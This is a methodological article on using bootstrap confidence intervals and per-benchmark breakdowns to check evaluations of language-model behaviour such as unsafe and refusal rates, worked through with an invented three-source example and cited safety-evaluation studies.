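# Bootstrap confidence intervals and breakdowns by benchmark as checks on evaluations of language-model behaviour

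## What the two checks are for

A behavioural evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does a particular thing, such as refusing a request, giving harmful help, or deceiving or flattering a user. Researchers give the model a set of prompts, label whether each response shows the behaviour, and report the share that does. Many studies take their prompts from several existing test sets (benchmarks) and report one overall figure, which might have been different with other prompts. Researchers usually address this concern with one or both of two checks. A bootstrap confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the figure, calculated by resampling the study's own prompts many times and recomputing the figure each time. A breakdown by benchmark repeats the analysis separately for each benchmark. The two checks protect against different mistakes, and there is another mistake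 that neither catches.

### A typical evaluation

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, studied whether models give more unsafe answers when they reason at length before answering. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, and collected one response to each. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each response safe or unsafe. A model or rule that labels responses in this way is called the judge. The unsafe rate is the fraction of responses the judge labels unsafe, and Latif and colleagues define it only for a specified model, prompt set and protocol.

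Including the prompt set in the definition makes sense because a model's unsafe rate can differ between benchmarks. The same version of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, had an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on AILuminate.

Other studies follow the same pattern. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports refusal rates for prompts from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, with a language model as judge and a bootstrap interval for each benchmark. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports unsafe rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and also averages the three. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), refusal rates of this sort directly inform safety policy documents and model cards, in which developers describe their models.

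A source benchmark, or source, is a benchmark that supplies prompts to a study. A pooled estimate is a rate or difference computed over all prompts together. Even a single benchmark often draws its items from several sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 33.6% of the benchmarks relied on a single source for their items, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks.

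### An invented example

Suppose a study uses 300 prompts from three sources, X, Y and Z. The model answers every prompt once under condition A and once under condition B. The conditions might be two system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message), or the model before and after further training. A judge labels all 600 responses. The numbers below are invented counts of the prompts on which the model showed the behaviour.

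| Source | Prompts | Under A | Under B | Under B only | Under A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 30 | 34 | 12 | 8 |
| Y | 60 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 40 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 300 | 50 | 73 | 36 | 13 |

The model showed the behaviour on 50 of 300 prompts under A (16.7%) and on 73 of 300 under B (24.3%), a pooled difference of 23/300, or +7.7 percentage points. The last two columns give the same difference, since the model showed the behaviour only under B on 36 prompts and only under A on 13, and 36 − 13 = 23. A paper based on these data would probably state in its abstract that condition B increases the rate of the behaviour by about eight percentage points.

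### From the prompts to a claim

The study uses these 300 prompts mainly to learn about a larger set, the target population, which might be all requests of a certain kind that users could send. Miller (2024) makes this idea explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions, and uses the observed scores to infer the average score over that population.

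Another draw would have given other prompts and a somewhat different result. This is sampling variation. Its usual measure is the standard error, the standard deviation that the result would have over many repeated draws. For a share *p* observed on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 30 of 100 responses show a behaviour, the estimate is 30% and the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), about 4.6 percentage points. Because the sample size is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

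Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller splits the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part, while asking more questions reduces both.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so 30 out of 100 gives a range of 21% to 39%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually does is called the method's coverage, and it can differ from 95%.

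Researchers can seldom test the coverage of confidence intervals in real evaluations, because they don't know the true value. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, could do so because he had an unusually large test set of 30,000 sentences. He measured quality with BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. His Spanish–English system scored 28.9 on the full set, which he treated as very nearly the true value. He then formed 100 test sets of 300 sentences each, spreading every set across the whole corpus, and computed a bootstrap interval from each small set alone. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained 28.9. A researcher with only one of the other three test sets could not have known that its interval missed the value.

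Most behavioural claims concern a difference between two models or conditions, and here it matters whether both answered the same prompts. If they answered separate sets, the comparison is unpaired and the uncertainties add up:

SE(difference) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

If the same prompts were used under A and B, the researcher can subtract the scores prompt by prompt. In the invented study, each prompt then contributes +1 (behaviour under B only), −1 (under A only) or 0, and the average of these values is the paired difference. Pairing leaves the pooled difference of +7.7 points unchanged but reduces its standard error, because a prompt that elicits the behaviour under A tends to elicit it under B as well, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. The variance of the per-prompt differences is the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores minus twice their covariance. If the two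 variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring more prompts.

Miller recommends the paired calculation whenever it is practical. Latif and colleagues could use it on Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, because they tested both settings on the same requests. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points across four model sizes, and the differences were significant in paired tests at the three smallest sizes.

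All these formulas assume that items are drawn at random, which benchmark builders rarely do. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied only on readily available data sets. A standard error for such a benchmark is still meaningful, but it may be hard to identify the population it refers to.

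### Three different artefacts

A critic who calls a result "an artefact of prompt selection" may mean that the result is a lucky draw, that it is source-driven, or that its sources are unrepresentative.

A **lucky draw** can happen even when the sources are suitable. Each source represents many more prompts than the study used, and the ones in the study happened to favour condition B. In Koehn's experiment, the Portuguese system beat the Danish system by 0.5 BLEU points on the full 30,000 sentences. He then compared the two on each of his 100 small test sets. Portuguese was significantly better on 12 of them, and the difference was not significant on 87. On the remaining one, Danish was significantly better, so a study using only that test set would have reported the wrong ranking with 95% confidence.

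The bootstrap checks for this by estimating how much the result would vary with a different draw of prompts. If the interval for the +7.7 points extended below zero, chance in the draw could plausibly explain the whole difference. An interval that excludes zero makes that explanation unlikely but doesn't rule it out, as the verdict for Danish shows. A breakdown by source is a poor substitute because each part has fewer prompts and is therefore more affected by chance.

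A **source-driven result** is a pooled figure whose size, or even existence, depends on one source or on the proportions in which the study mixed its sources. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example. The analysis pooled problems from three mathematics competitions and fitted a slope against the rate at which a model solves a problem in a single attempt. For GPT-OSS-120B, one pooled slope was +1.14. Separate fits gave +1.92 for AIME 2025, +3.46 for Brumo 2025 and −0.14 for HMMT February 2026, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. A reader who saw only the pooled slope could conclude that the effect held for competition mathematics in general, when it appeared in only two of the three competitions.

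The proportion of prompts drawn from each benchmark can also change the pooled rate, even when no single benchmark stands out. One OLMo 3 model, for example, had unsafe rates of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on AILuminate. A study that took 90% of its prompts from SORRY-Bench and the rest from AILuminate would correctly report a pooled rate of about 4.5% for this model, while a study with those proportions reversed would correctly report about 9.2%.

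The choice of average has a similar effect. *Safety for Whom?* uses 602 prompts from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. Its average of the three benchmark rates gives WildJailbreak a weight of one third, whereas pooling all the prompts would give it 69%. According to the paper, its script averages whichever benchmark scores are present, so a missing score changes what the average means without warning.

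A bootstrap over all prompts together does not reveal whether a result depends on the mix of sources. Redrawing from a pool that is two thirds source X produces new pools that are also about two thirds source X, so a result that depends on that mix will look stable. The breakdown by source is the right check because it shows the result for each source separately. It usually casts doubt on how widely the claim applies, so "B increases the behaviour" may have to become "B increases the behaviour on prompts like those in one benchmark".

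It therefore makes sense for a study to include both checks, as some do. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a study of whether persuasive conversation can make a model abandon a correct answer, includes bootstrap intervals and a breakdown by data set in its appendices.

With **unrepresentative sources**, all the benchmarks differ from the target population in the same direction. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so AIME scores would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Adding more exams of the same type would narrow the interval, and the exams might agree with one another, but the estimate would still be wrong for arithmetic with large numbers.

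The same worry applies to behavioural benchmarks. The harmful prompts in JailbreakBench include plain one-line requests, such as asking for an explanation of how to tamper with voting machines. If all three sources in a study contained only such requests, but the claim was about users who work up to a harmful question over a long conversation, the +7.7 points could be stable under resampling and equal in every source even if the true difference for those users were zero.

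Koehn's corpus gives an idea of how large this error can get. Before building his well-spread test sets, Koehn cut its 30,000 sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic, style and original language, and the same translation system scored anywhere from 21 to 37 depending on the block, compared with 27 to 31 on the well-spread sets. The first two bootstrap intervals he lists for those sets are 4.2 and 5.5 points wide. Someone who had only the lowest-scoring block would see no sign of a problem, but an interval of similar width around its score would end about five points below the near-true score of 28.9.

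Neither check can detect unrepresentative sources, because both use only prompts already in the study. Some papers acknowledge this limit. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, computes its intervals from 2,000 bootstrap rounds and states that they assume the scenarios are a representative sample of a broader domain. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) limits its bootstrap to sampling variability "given the corpus we use". A reader who wants to generalize beyond these prompts needs evidence from outside the data, either new prompts from the target population or a convincing account of how the benchmark builders found the old ones.

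### Where the checks come from

Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, introduced the bootstrap in a 1977 lecture and published it two years later in *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979). He presented it as a more basic and more widely applicable relative of the jackknife, an older technique that recomputes a result with each observation left out in turn. The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample when the only information is one random sample from an unknown distribution. It uses the observed sample in place of that distribution and draws new samples from it. Efron's first example shows that this reproduces the textbook formula for a simple proportion, so the benefit comes with less convenient statistics, such as the median. The jackknife's estimate of the median's variance is wrong even in very large samples, while the bootstrap's is correct.

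BLEU, a machine translation metric, is not an average of scores for single sentences, so the usual formula for a standard error does not apply to it. A few papers had hinted at bootstrap tests without explaining their procedure. Koehn then described one for single systems and for pairs, and checked it against his large corpus. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, describe tests of this family as the de facto standard in toolkits for evaluating language technology. They also describe a choice in multilingual research that resembles the one between a breakdown and a pooled estimate. Some papers report each language separately, with conclusions of the form "better on 13 out of 43 language pairs", and others combine all languages into one score. They argue that the selection of languages or tasks is a source of variation, in addition to the selection of test items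 within each.

Evaluations of large language models were slow to adopt any of this. Among the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The count includes no papers after 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which repeats the figure, points out that a comparison without error bars may still reflect a real difference, but lacks the analysis needed to support a strong claim.

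Miller's article, from November 2024, called directly for that analysis. But he considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average over many independent questions, where the ordinary standard error is enough, and would keep it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. The pooled difference in the invented study is a plain average, so the standard error formula would suit the estimator. The sampling scheme is less simple, because the prompts come in batches of 200, 60 and 40 from three separate benchmarks and are not obviously a single random sample. Anyone who bootstraps them has to decide what to resample.

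## Computing a bootstrap interval over prompts

A study's target population consists of prompts, so the resampling unit, which the bootstrap redraws as a whole, should be a prompt with all its data. That data includes one or more responses under each of A and B, and the judge's label for every response. Splitting up the unit can make the interval much too wide or much too narrow.

### The procedure step by step

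The invented study's data fit in a table of 300 rows, one per prompt. Each row holds the prompt's source and its paired difference (+1, −1 or 0). The bootstrap takes four steps.

1. Draw 300 rows at random, putting each row back before drawing the next. Some prompts will turn up two or three times and others not at all. A typical resample contains about 190 of the 300 prompts.
2. Recompute the statistic on the resample, exactly as on the original data. Here that means adding up the 300 differences and dividing by 300.
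3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000, and keep every result.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

One resample might contain 41 prompts with the behaviour under B only and 11 with it under A only, a difference of 30/300, or +10.0 points. The next might contain 33 and 15, which gives +6.0. Over many resamples the results centre on the observed +7.7 points with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and this standard deviation is the bootstrap's estimate of the standard error. The percentile interval runs from about +3.2 to +12.2 points. (Every result is a multiple of 1/300, so software may print slightly different ends, such as +3.3 and +12.0. The figures here smooth over that.)

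For a plain average like this one, a formula gives the same answer without any simulation. The mean of the squared differences is 49/300, because 49 prompts have a difference of +1 or −1, so

SE = √((49/300 − 0.0767²)/300) = 0.0229,

or 2.29 points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of +7.7 again gives +3.2 to +12.2.

Zero is well outside this interval, so the +7.7 points pass the first check.

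### Keeping the two conditions together

A programmer might instead redraw 300 responses from condition A and, separately, 300 from condition B, then subtract the two rates. The estimate would still be +7.7 points, but the interval would run from about +1.2 to +14.1, nearly 13 points wide instead of nine. Separate redrawing loses the benefit of pairing, which is large here because the model showed the behaviour under both conditions on 37 prompts, and outcomes under the two conditions have a correlation of about 0.5.

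The wider interval describes a different study, in which each condition had its own prompts. If the effect were smaller, a researcher who broke up the pairs could easily miss a difference that the data support.

### Keeping repeated responses together

Results based on a single response to each prompt can be misleading. Latif and colleagues compared a reasoning model with versions they had trained further for safety. They twice collected one response per prompt from the same models, with the same recorded settings and decoding that always picks the most likely next word. One trained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. For their main comparison, they therefore collected eight responses to each of 200 prompts.

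Eight responses to each of the 200 prompts make 1,600 responses per model, but these are not independent observations. If a model always refused or always complied with a given prompt, its second to eighth responses would add no information to the first. Miller points out that a standard error that treats all the answers as independent is wrong for this reason. Latif and colleagues resampled the 200 prompts, and included all eight responses from every model each time they drew a prompt. For their proposed training method, the estimated change in the unsafe rate was −5.5 points, with an interval of −7.6 to −3.5. They trained one model per method, so the interval doesn't account for any variation between training runs.

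In a 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed used simulation to compare five other ways to resample repeated responses. A simulated model assigned each input to one of four categories and was right 70% of the time. Indeed generated 2,000 data sets for each setting, computed an interval from 5,000 resamples of each, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy of 70%. The results below are for 200 inputs with five responses each, except in the first row, where each input has one response.

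| What each resample contains | Coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, each with its only response | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, each with one of its five responses picked at random | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, each with all five responses | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Inputs, with five responses redrawn from each input's own five | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Inputs, each with its most common label | 0.0% | 8.9 |

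The method that Latif and colleagues used, resampling whole inputs with all their responses, gave the narrowest intervals and coverage close to 95%. Picking one response per input gave intervals that were too wide, because they had the spread of a one-response study while the estimate averaged five responses per input. Resampling both the inputs and the responses within them roughly double-counted the randomness of the responses, because the variation between input averages already includes it.

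The last row fails for a different reason. A majority vote over several responses can be more or less accurate than a single response. With three responses that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, so an interval around the majority's accuracy will usually miss 70%. A behavioural study would have the same problem if it labelled a prompt "unsafe" when most of its responses were unsafe, then reported the share of unsafe prompts as the rate for a single response.

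Indeed's ranking of the methods is probably reliable, but the gain from repetition in the table is unusually large. How much repetition helps depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between prompts rather than within them. With *k* responses per prompt, the width of the interval shrinks to a fraction

√((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*)

of its width with one response. In the simulation an input's chance of a correct response depended only on its true category and ranged from 62% to 77%. The inputs were therefore almost equally difficult, ρ was only 0.025, and five responses cut the width by more than half. Real prompts can differ much more. Indeed also ran five language models on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the mathematics questions, ρ for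 this difference was 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B. Five runs per question cut the width of the interval by 54% for Qwen and by 3% for Gemma.

Treating every response as independent understates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). None of the five methods in Indeed's simulation makes this mistake, so the simulation doesn't measure its effect. For five responses, the factor is only 1.05 at the simulation's value of ρ, but about 2 when ρ is 0.8. Refusals may well be closer to the second case, since many requests are either clearly acceptable or clearly not.

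### The number of resamples and the choice of percentiles

More resamples make the computation more precise but add no data, so a paper's report of "20,000 bootstrap samples" doesn't indicate its sample size. In the invented study, the lower end of the interval would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points with 1,000 resamples and about 0.06 with 10,000. The interval would stay about nine points wide however many resamples were drawn, because they all come from the same 300 prompts. Halving its width would take about 1,200 prompts.

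Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know About the Bootstrap*, notes that the percentile interval is less accurate than the ordinary *t*-interval in small samples but more accurate in larger ones. The *t*-interval extends slightly more than 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A common refinement of the percentile interval is the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which uses the same resamples but takes different percentiles. One correction depends on the share of bootstrap results that fall below the original estimate, which would be one half if the distribution were centred on it. The other depends on skewness, estimated by leaving out each prompt in turn and recomputing the statistic.

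For the invented study, both corrections are tiny. The BCa method would use about the 2.7th and 97.7th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, raising each end of the interval by less than 0.1 points. Indeed also found no measurable benefit when the statistic was a simple accuracy. For Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. BCa makes sense for ratios and other skewed statistics, but a rate or a difference between rates seldom needs it. BCa estimates its corrections from the sample, so they are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

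### Resampling within each source

So far each resample has come from all 300 prompts together, so the number from each source has varied by chance. Source Y supplied 60 prompts, but a resample will usually include between 46 and 74 draws from Y. Resamples with more draws from Y tend to show larger differences, because the difference is larger in Y than in the other two sources.

However, the researchers chose those numbers and would presumably choose the same ones if they repeated the study. Stratified resampling therefore keeps them fixed. It draws 200 prompts from X, 60 from Y and 40 from Z, each with replacement, then combines them and computes the pooled difference as before. For the invented study, this gives an interval of about +3.4 to +12.0 points.

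The interval is narrower because the variance of the per-prompt differences has two parts. Write *wₖ* for the share of prompts from source *k*, *Vₖ* for the variance of the differences within that source, *dₖ* for their average, and *d* for the pooled difference. If all prompts go into one pool, the variance of the bootstrap results is

(1/*n*) × [Σ *wₖVₖ* + Σ *wₖ*(*dₖ* − *d*)²].

The first sum is the variation within sources, which is 0.1450 in the invented study, and the second is the variation between sources, which is 0.0125. Stratified resampling holds the number of prompts from each source fixed, which removes the second sum and lowers the standard error from 2.29 to 2.20 points. If all three sources had the same average difference, the second sum would be zero and stratifying would not change the standard error.

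The choice between the two methods should depend on how the researchers collected the prompts, not on which interval looks better. If they took a fixed number from each benchmark, stratified resampling matches the study. If they drew 300 prompts at random from a combined collection, the number from each benchmark varied by chance, so resampling all the prompts together is appropriate. Both methods resample only prompts from X, Y and Z, so neither interval covers the uncertainty about results on a fourth benchmark.

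Stratified resampling underestimates variance, especially when the groups are small. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) derives the bootstrap variance of a group's average as (*nₖ* − 1)/*nₖ*² times the usual sample variance, where *nₖ* is the number of observations in the group. The correct multiplier is 1/*nₖ*, so the bootstrap's estimate is (*nₖ* − 1)/*nₖ* times what it should be. For groups of 200, 60 and 40 prompts, these factors are 0.995, 0.983 and 0.975, and the standard error of the pooled difference is less than 1% too small.

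Stratifying more finely can make the interval too narrow. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 44 categories of ten prompts each. Resampling within each category would multiply each variance by 0.9 and make the standard error about 5% too small. With only two prompts per category, the factor would be one half, the standard error would be 29% too small, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. With one prompt per category, every resample would be identical to the original data and the interval would have zero width.

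The size of the groups causes this error, so adding more groups of the same size does not reduce it. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) therefore restricts its stratified bootstrap to a small number of large groups. *Proof* (2021), a technical paper on approximate database queries, warns that intervals may be too narrow when a group has few samples, for example fewer than 30. Researchers can merge small groups. They can also draw *nₖ* − 1 observations from each group instead of *nₖ*, which gives the correct variance for an average.

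### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose a model is tested on 50 prompts and never shows the behaviour. Every resample then also contains no cases, so the bootstrap interval is [0, 0]. This is too narrow, because a model with a true rate of 3% would produce no cases in 50 prompts about 22% of the time. The ordinary standard error formula has the same defect, since √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is zero when the observed rate *p* is zero.

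*Bayesian Modeling and Prediction of Generalized Contact Matrices* (2026), a paper about surveys of social contacts, gives the general cause, which is that the bootstrap can only reuse values already in the sample, so its average can never fall outside their range. If a small sample misses part of the population's range, the bootstrap underestimates the variance. BCa can't fix this, because it has nothing to correct when every resample gives the same estimate.

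The Wilson interval, a method from 1927 for a single proportion, handles the case well. The ordinary interval computes one standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true rate *p* and asks whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that would hold if *p* were true. The interval consists of all the values that pass. With an observed rate of zero, the condition is

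*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and solving it gives an upper end of 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²). For 50 prompts this is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. A careful report would therefore say that the model showed the behaviour on none of 50 prompts, with a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1%. When the rate is moderate and the sample larger, the choice of method hardly matters. For 30 cases in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval is 22% to 40%, compared with 21% to 39% from the ordinary formula.

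A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of the true rate is before the study, and updates it with the data. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start, the updated distribution after *s* cases in *n* prompts is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*. The middle 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval, which runs from 0.05% to 7.0% for 0 cases in 50 prompts.

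### How small is too small?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each data set they computed several intervals, including the ordinary (normal-theory) interval and a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

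Both of these methods had coverage well below the stated level in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of them for a single rate. In a separate simulation of two models answering the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage far below the stated level in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing in such comparisons. A version that is easier to program draws a rate for each model from its own beta distribution, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this many times, but it loses the precision gained from pairing.

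Much of the failure comes from intervals with no width, which occur when a data set contains only successes or only failures. Such an interval will almost certainly miss the true rate. If every true rate is equally likely, so is every possible number of successes, and the chance of getting such a data set from *n* questions is 2/(*n* + 1). The chance is 50% with three questions, 18% with ten, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. With 100 questions, these cases account for about two of the 7.5 percentage points of misses.

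The simplest bootstrap did better in Indeed's simulation, with 95.2% coverage for 100 inputs and one response each, because Indeed fixed the true rate at 70%. Bowyer and colleagues included rates close to 0 and 1, where the bootstrap works worst. Such rates are more relevant to many safety evaluations, because developers train models to make harmful behaviour rare. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, three commercial models had unsafe rates between 2.5% and 5.5%.

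The comparison favours the Bayesian method because its prior was the same distribution from which Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates, which guarantees correct coverage on average. They recognized this and also ran simulations in which the prior differed from the distribution of true rates, for example with models that mostly succeed or mostly fail. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones in these simulations and often did better, especially in small samples. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good performance doesn't depend on this match.

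Defenders of the ordinary methods can reply that these methods work well enough for large samples, which many benchmarks provide. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, and that it is hard to know in advance whether a sample is large enough. They deliberately don't name a minimum size.

When a behaviour is rare, the reliability of a bootstrap interval depends more on the number of cases than on the number of prompts. If a model deceives users on 0.1% of prompts, about 37% of studies with 1,000 prompts would find no deception, so a bootstrap interval would contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. The invented study has only 300 prompts, but its two conditions gave different results on 49 of them, which is enough for both the bootstrap and the ordinary formula to be adequate.

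### A result on the borderline

Even with more than 1,600 prompts, two sound methods can disagree about whether a difference is significant at the 5% level. Latif and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models with reasoning ("thinking") on and off. For the largest, Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 1.72 percentage points among the 1,626 prompts with an answer recorded in both settings. Their bootstrap redrew prompts within each benchmark 20,000 times and gave a 95% interval of +0.06 to +3.44, which excludes zero. An exact McNemar test on the same data gave *p* = 0.0535, which is above the 0.05 cutoff.

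The McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the two settings gave different results. The published difference and *p*-value imply that there were 196 of these, 112 where the answer was unsafe only with thinking on and 84 where it was unsafe only with thinking off. If thinking made no difference, each of the 196 would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 112 to 84, in either direction, would be 5.35%.

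The bootstrap starts from the observed difference and estimates how much it would vary with other prompts, whereas the exact test assumes there is no difference. In large samples the two approaches usually agree, and here they nearly do. Most of the remaining gap arises because counts are whole numbers. The exact test includes the full probability of a 112–84 split, while the normal approximation to the same test smooths over the steps between counts. That approximation gives 28/√196 = 2.0 standard errors and *p* = 0.046, which is on the same side of the threshold as the bootstrap result.

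The lower end of the interval, +0.06 points, is one prompt out of 1,626, the smallest increase a study of this size can measure. If the judge had labelled one of the 112 unsafe answers as safe, the lower end would have dropped to about zero. The treatment of missing answers matters as much. Another ten prompts had no recorded answer with thinking on, and the published counts imply that two of them had an unsafe answer with thinking off. Leaving these ten out is reasonable, since a missing answer isn't a refusal. But counting them as "not unsafe" would reduce the difference to 26 prompts out of 1,636, and the interval would include zero.

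A result that depends on one label or on how ten missing answers are handled should not be called robust, even though its bootstrap interval excludes zero. Latif and colleagues report both methods and describe the result as not significant. They also note that it was one of six such comparisons, and that a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require *p* below about 0.0083.

Their evidence is much stronger for a broader measure, which counts a response as unsafe if either the final answer or the visible reasoning contains harmful help. On that measure, turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate by 5.20 points (interval +3.43 to +6.97, *p*-value below one in ten million). The data firmly support the claim that thinking makes this model's visible output less safe on these prompts, but they don't establish whether it makes the final answers less safe.

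## Breaking the result down by source benchmark

The invented study's pooled interval, +3.2 to +12.2 points, excludes zero, but most of the effect comes from source Y, which supplied only a fifth of the prompts. A breakdown by source shows this in four steps: estimating the effect in each source, recomputing the pooled result without each source in turn, recomputing it with different weights, and testing whether the sources differ by more than chance would explain.

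### The effect in each source

The researcher first computes a paired difference and an interval from each source's prompts alone.

| Source | Prompts | Rate under A | Rate under B | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 15.0% | 17.0% | +2.0 | −2.4 to +6.4 |
| Y | 60 | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 | +16.7 to +43.3 |
| Z | 40 | 20.0% | 22.5% | +2.5 | −10.4 to +15.4 |
| All | 300 | 16.7% | 24.3% | +7.7 | +3.2 to +12.2 |

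Condition B more than doubled the rate in Y and barely changed it in the other two sources. None of the three estimates is close to the pooled +7.7.

X and Z have almost the same estimate, and both intervals include zero, but they support different conclusions. The interval for X ends at +6.4, so the data are hard to reconcile with an effect in X as large as the pooled one. The interval for Z reaches +15.4, twice the pooled effect, so reporting "no effect in Z" would be a mistake, because there is too little data to rule one out. The two conditions gave different results on only seven of Z's 40 prompts, and narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 270 prompts.

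### Leaving out each source in turn

The leave-one-source-out analysis shows how much the pooled result depends on each source.

| Source left out | Prompts remaining | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | +7.7 | +3.2 to +12.2 |
| X | 100 | +19.0 | +9.1 to +28.9 |
| Y | 240 | +2.1 | −2.2 to +6.3 |
| Z | 260 | +8.5 | +3.7 to +13.2 |

Without Y, the estimate falls by almost three quarters and the interval includes zero. Removing any source leaves fewer prompts, which usually widens the interval and can be enough to make it include zero. But the interval without Y is slightly narrower than the original, so it includes zero because the estimate fell. The study therefore provides good evidence that B increases the behaviour on prompts like those in Y, but little evidence that it does so on other prompts.

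*Relic* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, reports this check compactly. It gives the full estimate, the smallest and largest estimates after removing each of the ten workloads in turn, and the number of intervals that stay above zero. For one outcome, the full estimate was +7.73 points, and the estimates after removal ranged from +6.58 to +9.27. Two of the ten intervals included zero, but no removal lowered the estimate by more than about 1.2 points, so those two intervals reflect limited precision more than dependence on one workload.

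Removing one benchmark at a time can miss a result's dependence on two similar benchmarks. Suppose Y had entered the invented study as two benchmarks of 30 prompts, each with half of Y's effect. Removing either one would leave an estimate of +5.2 points, with an interval of +0.8 to +9.6, and the result would appear to hold. This could easily happen in practice because many benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones. Researchers should therefore remove related benchmarks together.

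The same method works for other groupings, such as the organization that built each model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' scores on two agent-safety benchmarks. With seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other. With 18 models, it was +0.02. Leaving out the models from one of the eight organizations at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, so the larger panel does not establish that the true correlation is zero.

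### Choosing the weights

Any overall figure is a weighted average of the source differences, Σ *wₖdₖ*, where the weights *wₖ* add up to one. If the weights are fixed in advance, its standard error is √(Σ *wₖ*²SE*ₖ*²). Which weights to use depends on what the researcher wants to know.

- **By number of prompts**, the invented study gives +7.7 points. This is the average effect over the prompts the study happened to use.
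- **Equally for each source**, it gives +11.5 points, with an interval of +5.1 to +17.9. This is the average effect over the three benchmarks, however large each one is.
- **By expected use**, the result depends on what users will send. If 80% of their requests resemble X, 5% resemble Y and 15% resemble Z, the effect is +3.5 points, with an interval of −0.6 to +7.5.

The same 600 responses thus support a clear increase under two sets of weights and an uncertain one under the third. Because X and Z have nearly equal effects, the overall figure is about 2.1 points plus 27.9 times the share of Y. The only weight worth debating is therefore Y's, which depends on how common Y-like requests are.

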